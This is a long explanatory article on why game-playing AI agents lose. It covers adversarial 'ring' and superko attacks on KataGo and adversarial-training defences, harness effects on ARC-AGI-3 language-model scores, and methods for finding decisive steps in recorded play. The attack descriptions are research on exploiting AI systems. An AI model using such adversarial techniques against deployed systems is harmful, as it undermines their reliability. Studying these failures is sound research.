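The ring attack still works against a deep search because the search relies on the network. The network chooses which moves to explore and evaluates the positions where each line stops. If it rates the ring as safe, every line that stops before the capture looks good for KataGo. Only lines that reach the capture, or come close to it, can correct the estimate. More visits let KataGo detect the danger a few moves earlier, but the group may already be impossible to save by then. In 25 games that KataGo lost with ten million visits,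 the last chance to save the group came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, two moves earlier than in the games with little search.

Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and reran KataGo on them with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. KataGo would make no mistakes with unlimited search, so limited search is part of why it loses these games. But limited search does not explain why the network rates a doomed ring as safe.

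### Would another kind of network help?

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. For the network to work out whether a long group is safe, information has to travel along the group from layer to layer. Wu suggested that in a ring this information goes round the loop and the network cannot detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count each liberty several times, so it might judge a ring with four liberties to be as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

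KataGo also receives liberty counts from a separate, hand-written algorithm, so the network has the correct number. Wu's idea could still be right, because the outcome of a fight depends on how the liberties will change as well as on how many there are now. But it is hard to test without finding the part of the network that does the counting.

The ring attack works on KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other strong programs, and all the ones with published designs use convolutional networks, which seemed to support an explanation based on convolution. One reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the research, also suspected convolution because extra training seemed to stop one version of the attack but leave programs vulnerable to the next, as one might expect if the flaw lay in the network's design.

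In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by building a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which a single layer can pass information between any two parts of the board. They trained it only on games it played against itself, so it could not have learned the weakness by imitating a convolutional program. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, it won two of three games against professionals. The loss began in a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier Go programs.

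The new program had the same weakness, so convolution is not necessary for the failure. Without further training, the original attacker beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits per move. A version of the attacker trained against the new program won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits per move. Pelrine also beat it with a ring.

Convolution could still make the failure worse, and results from a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer layers support this possibility. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that the ring attacker succeeded against the comparison programs in 70.44 percent of cases on average, and significantly less often against the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues note that the hybrid remained vulnerable, and they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the reader who had suspected convolution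 conceded the point, but remarked that the attack on the transformer looked different, so convolution might have shaped the original attack.

### Rings are rare in self-play

The leading explanation is now that KataGo encountered too few rings in training. It learns by playing against itself, and two strong players rarely produce a large ring with an enemy group inside. The attacker creates this position by giving up most of the board, which a good player would not normally do.

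Wu supports this explanation by pointing out that capturing races in Go vary enormously. Self-play covers the ordinary kinds reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings, which vary just as much. The loop can be large or small and have an eye or not, the group inside can be alive or dead, and the groups involved can have different numbers of liberties. What the network learns from ordinary races also carries over poorly to rings, so it is left with many separate flaws. An attacker finds one or two of them, more or less by accident, and has no reason to look for others once it is winning.

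Self-play may also keep KataGo from correcting the mistake. If KataGo rates a doomed ring as safe, the copy it plays against makes the same error and has no reason to attack the ring. The ring then survives, which makes rings look safe in the training data. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only against an equal that reasons the same way may discourage exploration.

If the argument is right, extra training on rings will help KataGo against the kinds included in the training but leave it vulnerable to others. Two of the defences that Tseng and colleagues studied can be used to check this.

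Wu began his own defence in December 2022 by starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had selected by hand. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 5.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence. Starting from the original KataGo network, they trained it to beat the attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18 percent of the games were against the latest attacker. With at least 16 visits per move, each new network usually beat every attacker it had been trained against.

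Both defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defended network | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original attacker, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | One that makes larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
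| | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |

All of these attackers use rings, but the rings differ in size, location, and especially the shape of the group inside. These differences are minor to a human player, who can defend against one kind about as easily as another. This fits Wu's argument well.

The defences made attacks harder. Retraining the original attacker against the May 2023 network took about half as much computation as its original training, yet it still won only 47 percent of its games against that network. Its win rate against the old network also fell, from 97.3 to 56 percent. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the attack that had been trained against it.

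The rarity of rings cannot fully explain these losses. After nine rounds of training, the network had played a great many games with rings and still lost to new kinds, whereas people can learn the general lesson from a short explanation. The network's difficulty applying what it learned about one kind of ring to another therefore matters at least as much as the small number of examples, and nobody has yet explained that difficulty.

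The lack-of-experience explanation is also hard to refute, because one can describe any new ring that beats KataGo as a kind it has rarely met. A stricter test would exclude one kind of ring from training, such as rings around a living group, and vary how many other kinds the training includes. If losses to the excluded kind fall steadily as the variety grows, lack of experience is a good explanation. If they hardly change, the fault more likely lies in how the network represents connected stones.

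### The gift of two stones

One attacker exploits a weakness that does not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet rely on rings. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits per move but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly places two stones where the attacker can capture them. Normally it could recapture one stone immediately, but in the positions the attacker sets up, superko forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker uses the extra turn to make a second eye, which saves a group that was dead.

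*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which this happens twice. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. After move 263, the attacker's group at the top needs only one more eye to live. KataGo gives away two stones there at move 344, the attacker captures them, and by move 347 the group is alive. The same thing happens on the left side at move 366 and decides the game.

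Wu examined this failure more directly than anyone has examined the rings. He took such positions, switched to a different version of the superko rule, and looked at the network's predictions without search. The predictions did not change, although the rule determines whether the gift is harmless or disastrous. The network's input includes the rules and marks the moves that superko forbids, so the network had the information but did not use it.

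In the experiment with the broken ring, the network made the opposite kind of error. Its estimate changed a great deal when the researchers altered a detail that should not have mattered, whereas in Wu's test with the gift it stayed the same when he altered a detail that should have reversed it. An advantage of Wu's test is that an unfamiliar arrangement of stones cannot explain the result, because he left the stones on the board unchanged.

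The reason the network ignores the rule is less certain. Wu's best guess is that it overgeneralised, learning that the shape is safe and missing the rare exception. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in nearly all positions, and similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, which explains why search corrects it more easily than the ring failure. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo with a single visit per move, but at 256 and 512 visits KataGo did not offer the gift.

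In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. Repeating his experiment on a later network would show what that network learned from them. Its predictions should change with the rule if it now takes the rule into account, but should be equally cautious under both versions if it has only learned to avoid the shape.

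## Language models on ARC-AGI-3: a fault of the player or of the test setup

The agents in the earlier cases had trained on the games they lost. A language model can also play a game it has never encountered, and it often writes out some of its reasoning between moves, which an analyst can compare with the moves themselves. But a fault in the harness that connects the model to the game can look like poor play. In 2026, analysts proposed both poor play and harness faults as explanations for low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

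### Puzzle games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 hand-made puzzle games without instructions. At each step, an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours and a set of legal actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The actions have names such as ACTION3, so the agent has to try them to learn what they do. It also has to work out what counts as winning.

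The score compares the number of actions an agent needs for each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed a level, according to its September 2026 report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent scores 100 percent if it completes every level of every game with no more actions than this baseline. Unsolved levels and wasted actions both lower the score.

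Anyone can play 25 of the games, known as the public set. Official scores come from a semi-private set of 55 others. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on that set and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

### Reading 160 replays against known solutions

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays, together with the models' written reasoning, to find out why the scores were so low. The analysts first wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then had a coding agent, Codex or Claude Code, compare each replay's reasoning with that strategy and look for where the reasoning went wrong. They summarised the results across games for each model, compared the two models, and had a person check the findings.

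A written solution lets the analyst tell whether the model dropped a correct idea or kept a false one. Without it, both would look like a change of mind.

The method is also prone to hindsight bias, because a reader who already has the answer can easily find a moment when the model seems to have nearly reached it. The automated reader's task was to find failure modes, and its accuracy at tracing a failure to a single step is in doubt. The human check helps, but ARC Prize does not report how many findings the check overturned or how often each kind of failure occurred. The replays came from the public games, so they do not show the plays behind the official scores.

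### Three patterns of failure

In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container of paint and dip it to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 noted by step 4 that ACTION3 rotates the container, and at step 6 that ACTION5 pours or dips the paint. It never combined the two observations into a plan, and it scored zero. ARC Prize uses the label "true local effect, false world model" for cases like this, where the model correctly observes what an action does but does not work out what the action is for. It found this pattern more often than any other.

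In the second pattern, the model treats the unfamiliar game as one from its training data. The replays contain references to Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout and scored zero. In cd82 it tried theories about falling sand and Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle. ARC Prize concludes that these analogies determine the model's actions, because it uses its moves to test the rules of the wrong game.

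The analogies could also be a symptom of not understanding the game. A model that has no idea how a game works may name a familiar one because it has no better guess, and it would play just as badly if it named none. Testing GPT-5.5 on a redrawn ls20 that keeps the same rules but no longer resembles Breakout would help show whether this is so. If the resemblance causes the failure, the model should make more progress in the redrawn game. If it names a different game and still scores zero, the resemblance was not the main problem.

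In the third pattern, the player wins a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleports the active character. The level was forgiving enough for this theory to succeed. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus had by then settled on clicking each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Like the maze in which grass and pill position always went together, the first level could not separate the true rule from the false one, so the error showed only on the second level.

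ARC Prize puts the game ar25 in the same category, but it fits poorly. Opus correctly recognised the mirrored movement in the first level at step 4. In the second level, at step 227, it also discovered the new rule, that the player can move the mirror's axis, but then drifted into invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. Failing to hold on to a correct rule is a different fault from carrying a false theory forward.

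### Two models in two setups

ARC Prize also found a difference between the models. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it, even if it was wrong. In cn04, a game where the player must rotate and place shapes, it discovered at step 23 that it could do this, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was treating meaningless changes in the top row as progress.

GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas than Opus but committed to fewer of them. In ar25, it named the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it identified the two targets and the second character that the player can switch to, but never turned this into a plan. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into the wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress its observations into a single theory.

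GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to make the model describe how it interpreted the game and what it planned to try. The official score comes from the standard test, while the quoted reasoning comes from the analysis-mode run.

This weakens the contrast. A model that has to describe its interpretation more explicitly may well list more interpretations, so some of GPT-5.5's indecision may come from the setup. The comparison changes the model and the setup at the same time, a problem the early moved-coin test also had. Running both models in both setups would separate their effects.

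### OpenAI changes the harness

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private set and 13.3 percent on the public one. These scores puzzled its developers, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. When they looked through some of its attempts, the model at first seemed not very bright to them, as it had to ARC Prize. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the poor performance to two features of the harness.

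The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also limited the history to 175,000 characters by dropping the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most about 42 grids fit.

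OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public set and produced a sixth as many output tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model generates. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

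For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The average is well below 100 because the baseline is the median number of actions among only those testers who completed a level, and about half of them needed more actions than that.

### What the higher score refutes

The model and the games stayed the same while the harness changed, so the harness must have caused a large part of Sol's poor result. Longer thinking cannot explain the gain, since Sol wrote far less. How much retained reasoning and compaction each contributed is less clear, because OpenAI gives a score only for the two together. It observed that Sol spent less time on each action and learned better over time once it retained its reasoning, and that compaction then improved the score further.

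The result therefore shows that the 13.3 percent score does not measure how well Sol can learn new games. It does not refute ARC Prize's account of the May replays, which came from two other models. The change recovered 25 of the 86.7 percentage points Sol had been missing, or about 29 percent, so most of Sol's failures remained.

The model also matters a great deal. With the original harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Sol 7.8 percent on the semi-private set, but part of this increase may come from a change to the default prompt. Around the time Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores from May and July are therefore not strictly comparable.

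ARC Prize and OpenAI were partly answering different questions. ARC Prize described which theories the models held and when they went wrong, while OpenAI found a reason why a correct theory might not last. In ar25, for example, Opus 4.7 discovered the movable axis at step 227. If the harness treated Opus in May as it treated Sol in July, the model could by then no longer see the grids from the start of the first level, and it might soon have lost the reasoning behind its discovery too. In that case, what ARC Prize described as drifting into invented rules may have happened because the model kept having to start again.

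Memory explains the failure in ka59 much less well than the one in ar25. A model that retains its reasoning also retains its false theories, so it might be even less likely to drop the idea that clicking fills a target. If memory was the main fault, retained reasoning should make failures like ar25's rare and leave failures like ka59's about as common as before. Applying ARC Prize's categories to Sol's replays from both harnesses would test this prediction, but OpenAI reports only scores and general observations.

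OpenAI could test the effect of memory by changing settings in the harness, whereas the same test in CoinRun would have required training a new agent.

### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize kept its standard harness simple on purpose. It argues that the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to keep in its visible notes. Every company's model gets the same interface, so their scores are comparable. ARC Prize also thinks that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines such an intelligence as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

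The human baseline gives a reason to blame the test setup. The people who set it could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, while a model in the standard harness keeps only what it writes in its notes. ARC Prize itself warns against mixing conditions in this way when it discusses a harness that lets models run code, because the human testers had no such tool.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

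In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to publish two scores, one from the standard harness and one from what it calls the provider adapter. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which ARC Prize reported both scores in detail. The model's best scores on the semi-private set were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider adapter. The table shows the results for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

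| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the adapter recovered 35.9 of the 37.3 points that Astra had lost in the standard harness, or 96 percent. A similar change recovered 29 percent of Sol's lost points, although that result comes from the public games. Sol still failed often when it could remember its reasoning. The harness's restriction on remembering reasoning therefore accounted for only a minor part of Sol's losses but nearly all of Astra's.

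The top row of the table complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should produce little or no private reasoning for the harness to discard, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. Preserved reasoning can hardly explain that gain. It more likely comes from how the two harnesses handle long conversations, or from some other difference between them.

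It is also odd that Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it might do some of this thinking in private reasoning and lose it after each move. If so, the replays should show longer notes with more rules at the "none" setting than at "low".

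### Scores that do not belong together

Because there are two harnesses and two sets of games, it is easy to compare scores that measure different things. The Decoder's article compared Sol's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the public set with OpenAI's settings, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that Opus 5's was an official result. With the same harness, Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the semi-private one, so the choice of games alone can make a large difference.

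Many reports later compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage left this out. Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7 percent, still eight times Sol's.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapter by December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2 percent.

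| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

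The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to show much about how models differ. Scores with the standard harness still separate the models, but they depend heavily on how well a model keeps notes for itself. Whether a loss with the standard harness is the player's fault depends on whether note-keeping counts as part of the game.

### Harnesses that make a model test its theory

Zeng and colleagues changed more than the memory. In their harness, Schema, the model has to write the rules of the game as a program. The harness checks the program's predictions against the recorded history, and the model plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35 percent on the public set, compared with 13.3 percent for the same model in the standard harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's two settings. A version with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude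 Fable 5 scored 99 percent.

This result fits ARC Prize's diagnosis. If models fail because they do not turn their observations into a correct theory of the game, a procedure that forces them to write and test one should help, and it helped a great deal. Sol could evidently find the rules of most of these games but did not do so reliably without that procedure.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of testing theories, because Schema also supplies a complete record of the game and a way to run code, either of which might help on its own. The researchers also reran any game that scored below 80, in Sol's case at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. A more informative comparison would remove only Schema's check against past observations. If the score then fell back towards 38 percent, testing theories would account for most of the improvement.

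Several harnesses with a similar check also do very well. Retrodict, which is listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, does not let the model act on a theory until it reproduces the recorded history, and it scored 99.9 percent on the public games for $654. Anyone designing a harness has access to the public games, so some of these designs may suit those games unusually well.

The approach also works with smaller models and unfamiliar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's annual competition that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents test theories with short bursts of actions and record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files that survive when the context fills up. Recording rejected hypotheses seems particularly useful in a game like ka59, where Opus 4.7 kept returning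 to a refuted theory. The entry scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, but Frieder attributes this to many design choices together, so the score does not show how much the files contributed.

Astra kept records of this kind without a special harness. ARC Prize found that its visible notes used its own compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. One note in the game wa30 listed the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. When the researchers allowed Astra to run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, extended it to cover fights and moving patrols, and added a program that compared its predictions with what happened. So none of the three patterns from May is an unavoidable weakness of language models.

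### What written reasoning can prove

The trace of cd82 shows that Opus 4.7 had correctly described ACTION3 by step 4, so any explanation in which the model never noticed the rotation is wrong. Traces are most useful for ruling out such explanations, which would be much harder with a network that produces no text, such as the one for CoinRun.

It is harder to show that a written belief caused a move. Opus wrote that a click teleports the active character in ka59, and it clicked. But it might have clicked anyway and made up the theory to go with the move. To test this, an analyst could return to the start of the second level, replace the sentence about teleporting with the true rule, and let the model continue from there many times. If its clicks change and it starts pushing shapes, the belief mattered, but if it keeps clicking the targets, the written theory was not causing the clicks. Replacing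 the sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length would show how much the editing itself disturbs the play.

Such an edit works only if the harness passes the text back to the model. If the harness discards private reasoning, a rule that appears only there cannot influence the next move, and not using it is not a reasoning failure. This is easy to miss in the May replays, because the analyst, or the coding agent doing the analysis, reads the whole trace. They may find a correct observation at step 4 that the player ignores from step 6 onwards, but the player may no longer have had that observation. To judge a step fairly, the analyst needs the exact input the model received at that step.

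A trace may also be incomplete. Evaluators found in 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so if an idea is missing from a trace, that is weak evidence that the model did not use it. Astra plays best with the provider adapter, but the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden from ARC Prize, so the analyst can see only Astra's actions and whatever visible text it produces.

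### Diagnosing failures from actions

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using only the player's moves to measure learning. It uses three games in which beginners tend to make an obvious but bad move. In a small version of Othello, that move is the one that turns over the most discs. In CircleCat, where the player has to fence in a cat, it is placing a wall as close to the cat as possible. In Four in a Row, it is extending or blocking the most visible line.

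A solver or search program rates every legal move. A position counts as a trap if the best move beats the obvious one by at least a fixed margin. The measure of trap avoidance is then

GTA = (trap positions where the player's move rates higher than the obvious one) / (all trap positions)

A player who chooses a better move than the obvious one in 14 of 20 traps scores 0.7. Over repeated games, people shifted fairly steadily towards moves that were good for the whole position. Language-model agents designed to learn from their own experience improved erratically and often lost their gains. This resembles the pattern ARC Prize described, in which an agent solves a level without learning the game, but the evidence here does not depend on anything the agent wrote.

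The measure also has a weakness. The obvious move in a trap is bad by definition, so a player choosing at random will often do better than one who makes it. A rising score is therefore good evidence of learning only if it rises above the score of random play. A low score shows that the agent falls for a certain kind of move, but not whether it never had the right idea or has lost it since the previous game.

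*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by what a game demands of the player. It tested 18 combinations of model and control method on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The models were weakest at timing, spatial navigation, and coordinating long sequences of actions. Their prompts contained the rules, so these failures cannot stem mainly from not discovering the rules, the problem that dominates ARC Prize's analysis.

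The design also rules out slow answers as a cause of failure, because the game pauses while the model computes its next move. A separate version without the pause measures the effect of delay. Ouyang and colleagues varied how many past rounds the agent could see and examined invalid actions separately. This let them check for some faults of memory and control before attributing failures to the model's decisions. On ARC-AGI-3, such checks came only after the first explanations of the low scores.

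## Automated and human search for the step that lost the game

The lost KataGo game described earlier lasted nearly 300 moves and produced a single result. A person, or a coding agent like the ones that read ARC Prize's replays, has to find the losing move among them with little more than that result as a guide. Every move also changes the positions that follow, and players recover from many of their mistakes, so finding a bad move is not enough to explain the loss.

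### Replacing one step

By the counterfactual definition, a step is decisive if replacing it with a better one changes the result. For an agent that draws its actions at random, the change is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of a′ at step t = P(win | do(a_t = a′)) − P(win | do(a_t = recorded action))

All replays start from the recorded situation at step t, and the agent chooses its own actions afterwards. The calculation is simple but takes a lot of compute. With five possible actions at each step, a 300-step game has 1,200 alternatives, and testing each one 100 times takes 120,000 replays.

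If the rules of the game are known, a program can help find the losing step without playing the game. Saulières describes a method, HXP, that finds the most important actions in a recorded sequence for any chosen property of its final state, such as the agent having failed. According to *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024), HXP scores an action by considering scenarios in which the agent did something else at that moment. This requires access to the agent's policy and to the exact rule that determines each next state.

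Occasionally the decisive step is obvious without replaying the game with a different move. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, a language model wrote and improved its own program for Gomoku, in which the first player with five stones in a row wins. In all 20 games against one opponent, the program built a row of four with both ends open, so a stone at either end would have won. At move 19 it instead blocked one of the opponent's two winning points, and the opponent won at the other on move 20.

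The program lost because it consulted its routines in a fixed order and played the first answer it got. Its attack and defence routines both worked, but in this case the defence routine answered first. Locating the losing step showed where to look in the program, and the record of which routines had run showed why it chose that move. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than 20 distinct losses would be.

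### Two errors that hide each other

Replacing one step at a time fails to find the cause of a loss when a playthrough contains two errors that are each enough to lose, because correcting one leaves the other in place. Suppose a platform level ends at a locked door on the far side of a bridge. At step 20 the character walks past the only key and cannot go back for it, and at step 60 it breaks the bridge.

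| Step 20 | Step 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the key | Breaks the bridge | Loss (the recorded play) |
| Takes the key | Breaks the bridge | Loss |
| Leaves the key | Spares the bridge | Loss |
| Takes the key | Spares the bridge | Win |

Correcting either step alone leaves the result unchanged, so neither counts as decisive, even though they were the only mistakes. The analyst could allow more than one correction. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* mentions a method by Tsirtsis and colleagues that finds the best alternative play differing from the recorded one in at most k actions. With k = 2, it would find both errors here. But a play of 300 steps has 44,850 pairs of steps, so replaying the game for every pair is rarely practical.

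Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, avoid the problem in another way. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the play τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(t) be the same play with step t corrected. Step t is then a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0

and if several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In constructing τ^(t), they keep everything before step t and also adjust the later actions so that they are correct. Correcting step 20 therefore includes sparing the bridge, and step 20 becomes the decisive error. Step 60 does not qualify, because by then the key is out of reach.

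The adjustment can make a harmless mistake count as the decisive step. Suppose the figure also stumbled harmlessly at step 5. Correcting that stumble and everything after it would win the level too, so step 5 is the decisive step under a literal reading of the definition. The result depends on whether the agent or a perfect player takes over after the correction, and an analyst who reports a decisive step should state which.

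### Predicting the result from the steps

Some methods try to avoid replays by learning from many recorded plays which steps go with winning. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict an agent's final reward from its states and actions, without access to the agent's network. The model turns each step t of play i into a number f_{i,t}, taking into account similar steps and similar plays, and then predicts

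final reward of play i ≈ Σ_t w_t f_{i,t}

The weight w_t represents the importance of step t. In the main version, it is the same for every play, so a large weight on step 40 means that step 40 tends to matter across plays. To explain one play, the researchers look for steps in it that correlate strongly with the generally important ones.

The steps that best predict a loss may not be the ones that caused it. In a lost rally of Pong, *EDGE* highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. These steps predict the loss well because by then it is nearly certain. The researchers concluded that the agent was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier, when the agent moved to the wrong place.

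To compare methods, Guo and colleagues designed a fidelity test. They take the longest unbroken run among the steps a method ranks highest, replay the game up to that run, make the agent act at random until it ends, and let the agent finish the game. If l is the length of the run, L the length of the whole play, and d the change in reward, the score in its later form is

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

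where d_max is the largest possible change. For example, if random play during 10 of 200 steps changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. A run of 40 steps with the same effect would score only 0.9. *EDGE* scored better than all the alternatives in the three main test games, which were Pong and two contests between simulated humanoid robots.

The test includes an intervention, but it measures where careless play would do damage. A step can score highly because the agent handled it perfectly.

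### Randomising the steps that do not matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, built the intervention into the method itself. They trained a second network, the mask, which decides at every step whether the agent may act as it chooses or must take a random action. The mask should randomise as many steps as possible while the agent's expected return stays the same. With π̄ for the original agent, π for the agent under the mask and η for expected return, the main objective is

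minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|

Never randomising a step would satisfy this perfectly, so the researchers add a bonus for randomised steps, although they set its weight to zero in five of their ten games. A step is important if the mask gives it a low probability of being randomised. In Pong, the important steps came when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle, and the agent could move at random without harm while the ball flew away.

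The ten games ranged from balancing a pole to Connect 4, the card game DouDizhu and StarCraft II. The mask changed the agents' returns by 5.17 percent on average and by 14.98 percent in the worst case, DouDizhu. *StateMask* had the highest fidelity in all ten, ahead of *EDGE* and two methods based on the value function. Cheng and colleagues think the value function does poorly because it gives similar values to many successive states. Advantage estimates had a related problem in CoinRun, where one death lowered the estimates for many of the preceding frames.

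The researchers also forced the agents to act at random in the 10 percent of steps each method ranked highest. Separately, they tried to repair the agents by training them further from those steps. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Game | Random actions, *EDGE* | Random actions, *StateMask* | Repair, *EDGE* | Repair, *StateMask* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −84.9 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
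| You-Shall-Not-Pass (robots) | −2.6 | −35.9 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −35.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −29.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −83.0 | – | – |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to *EDGE*. Guo and colleagues reported a drop of 35.1 points in the robot game from a similar attack on 30 steps.

The repairs achieved much less than the attacks, partly because the agents were already good. The Pong agent won about 91 percent of its rounds, so a gain of 1.9 percentage points was roughly a fifth of the possible improvement. Another reason is that the method searches for steps where the choice of action matters, and a strong agent already chooses well at most of them.

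This method also has trouble with two errors that hide each other. If an agent always leaves the key behind and always breaks the bridge, the mask can randomise either step without changing the return. Randomising both would sometimes win the level, and the objective penalises any change in return, up or down. The mask should therefore randomise only one of the two steps, but the objective does not determine which. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may similarly miss good and bad steps whose effects cancel out.

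### Repairing an agent from its critical steps

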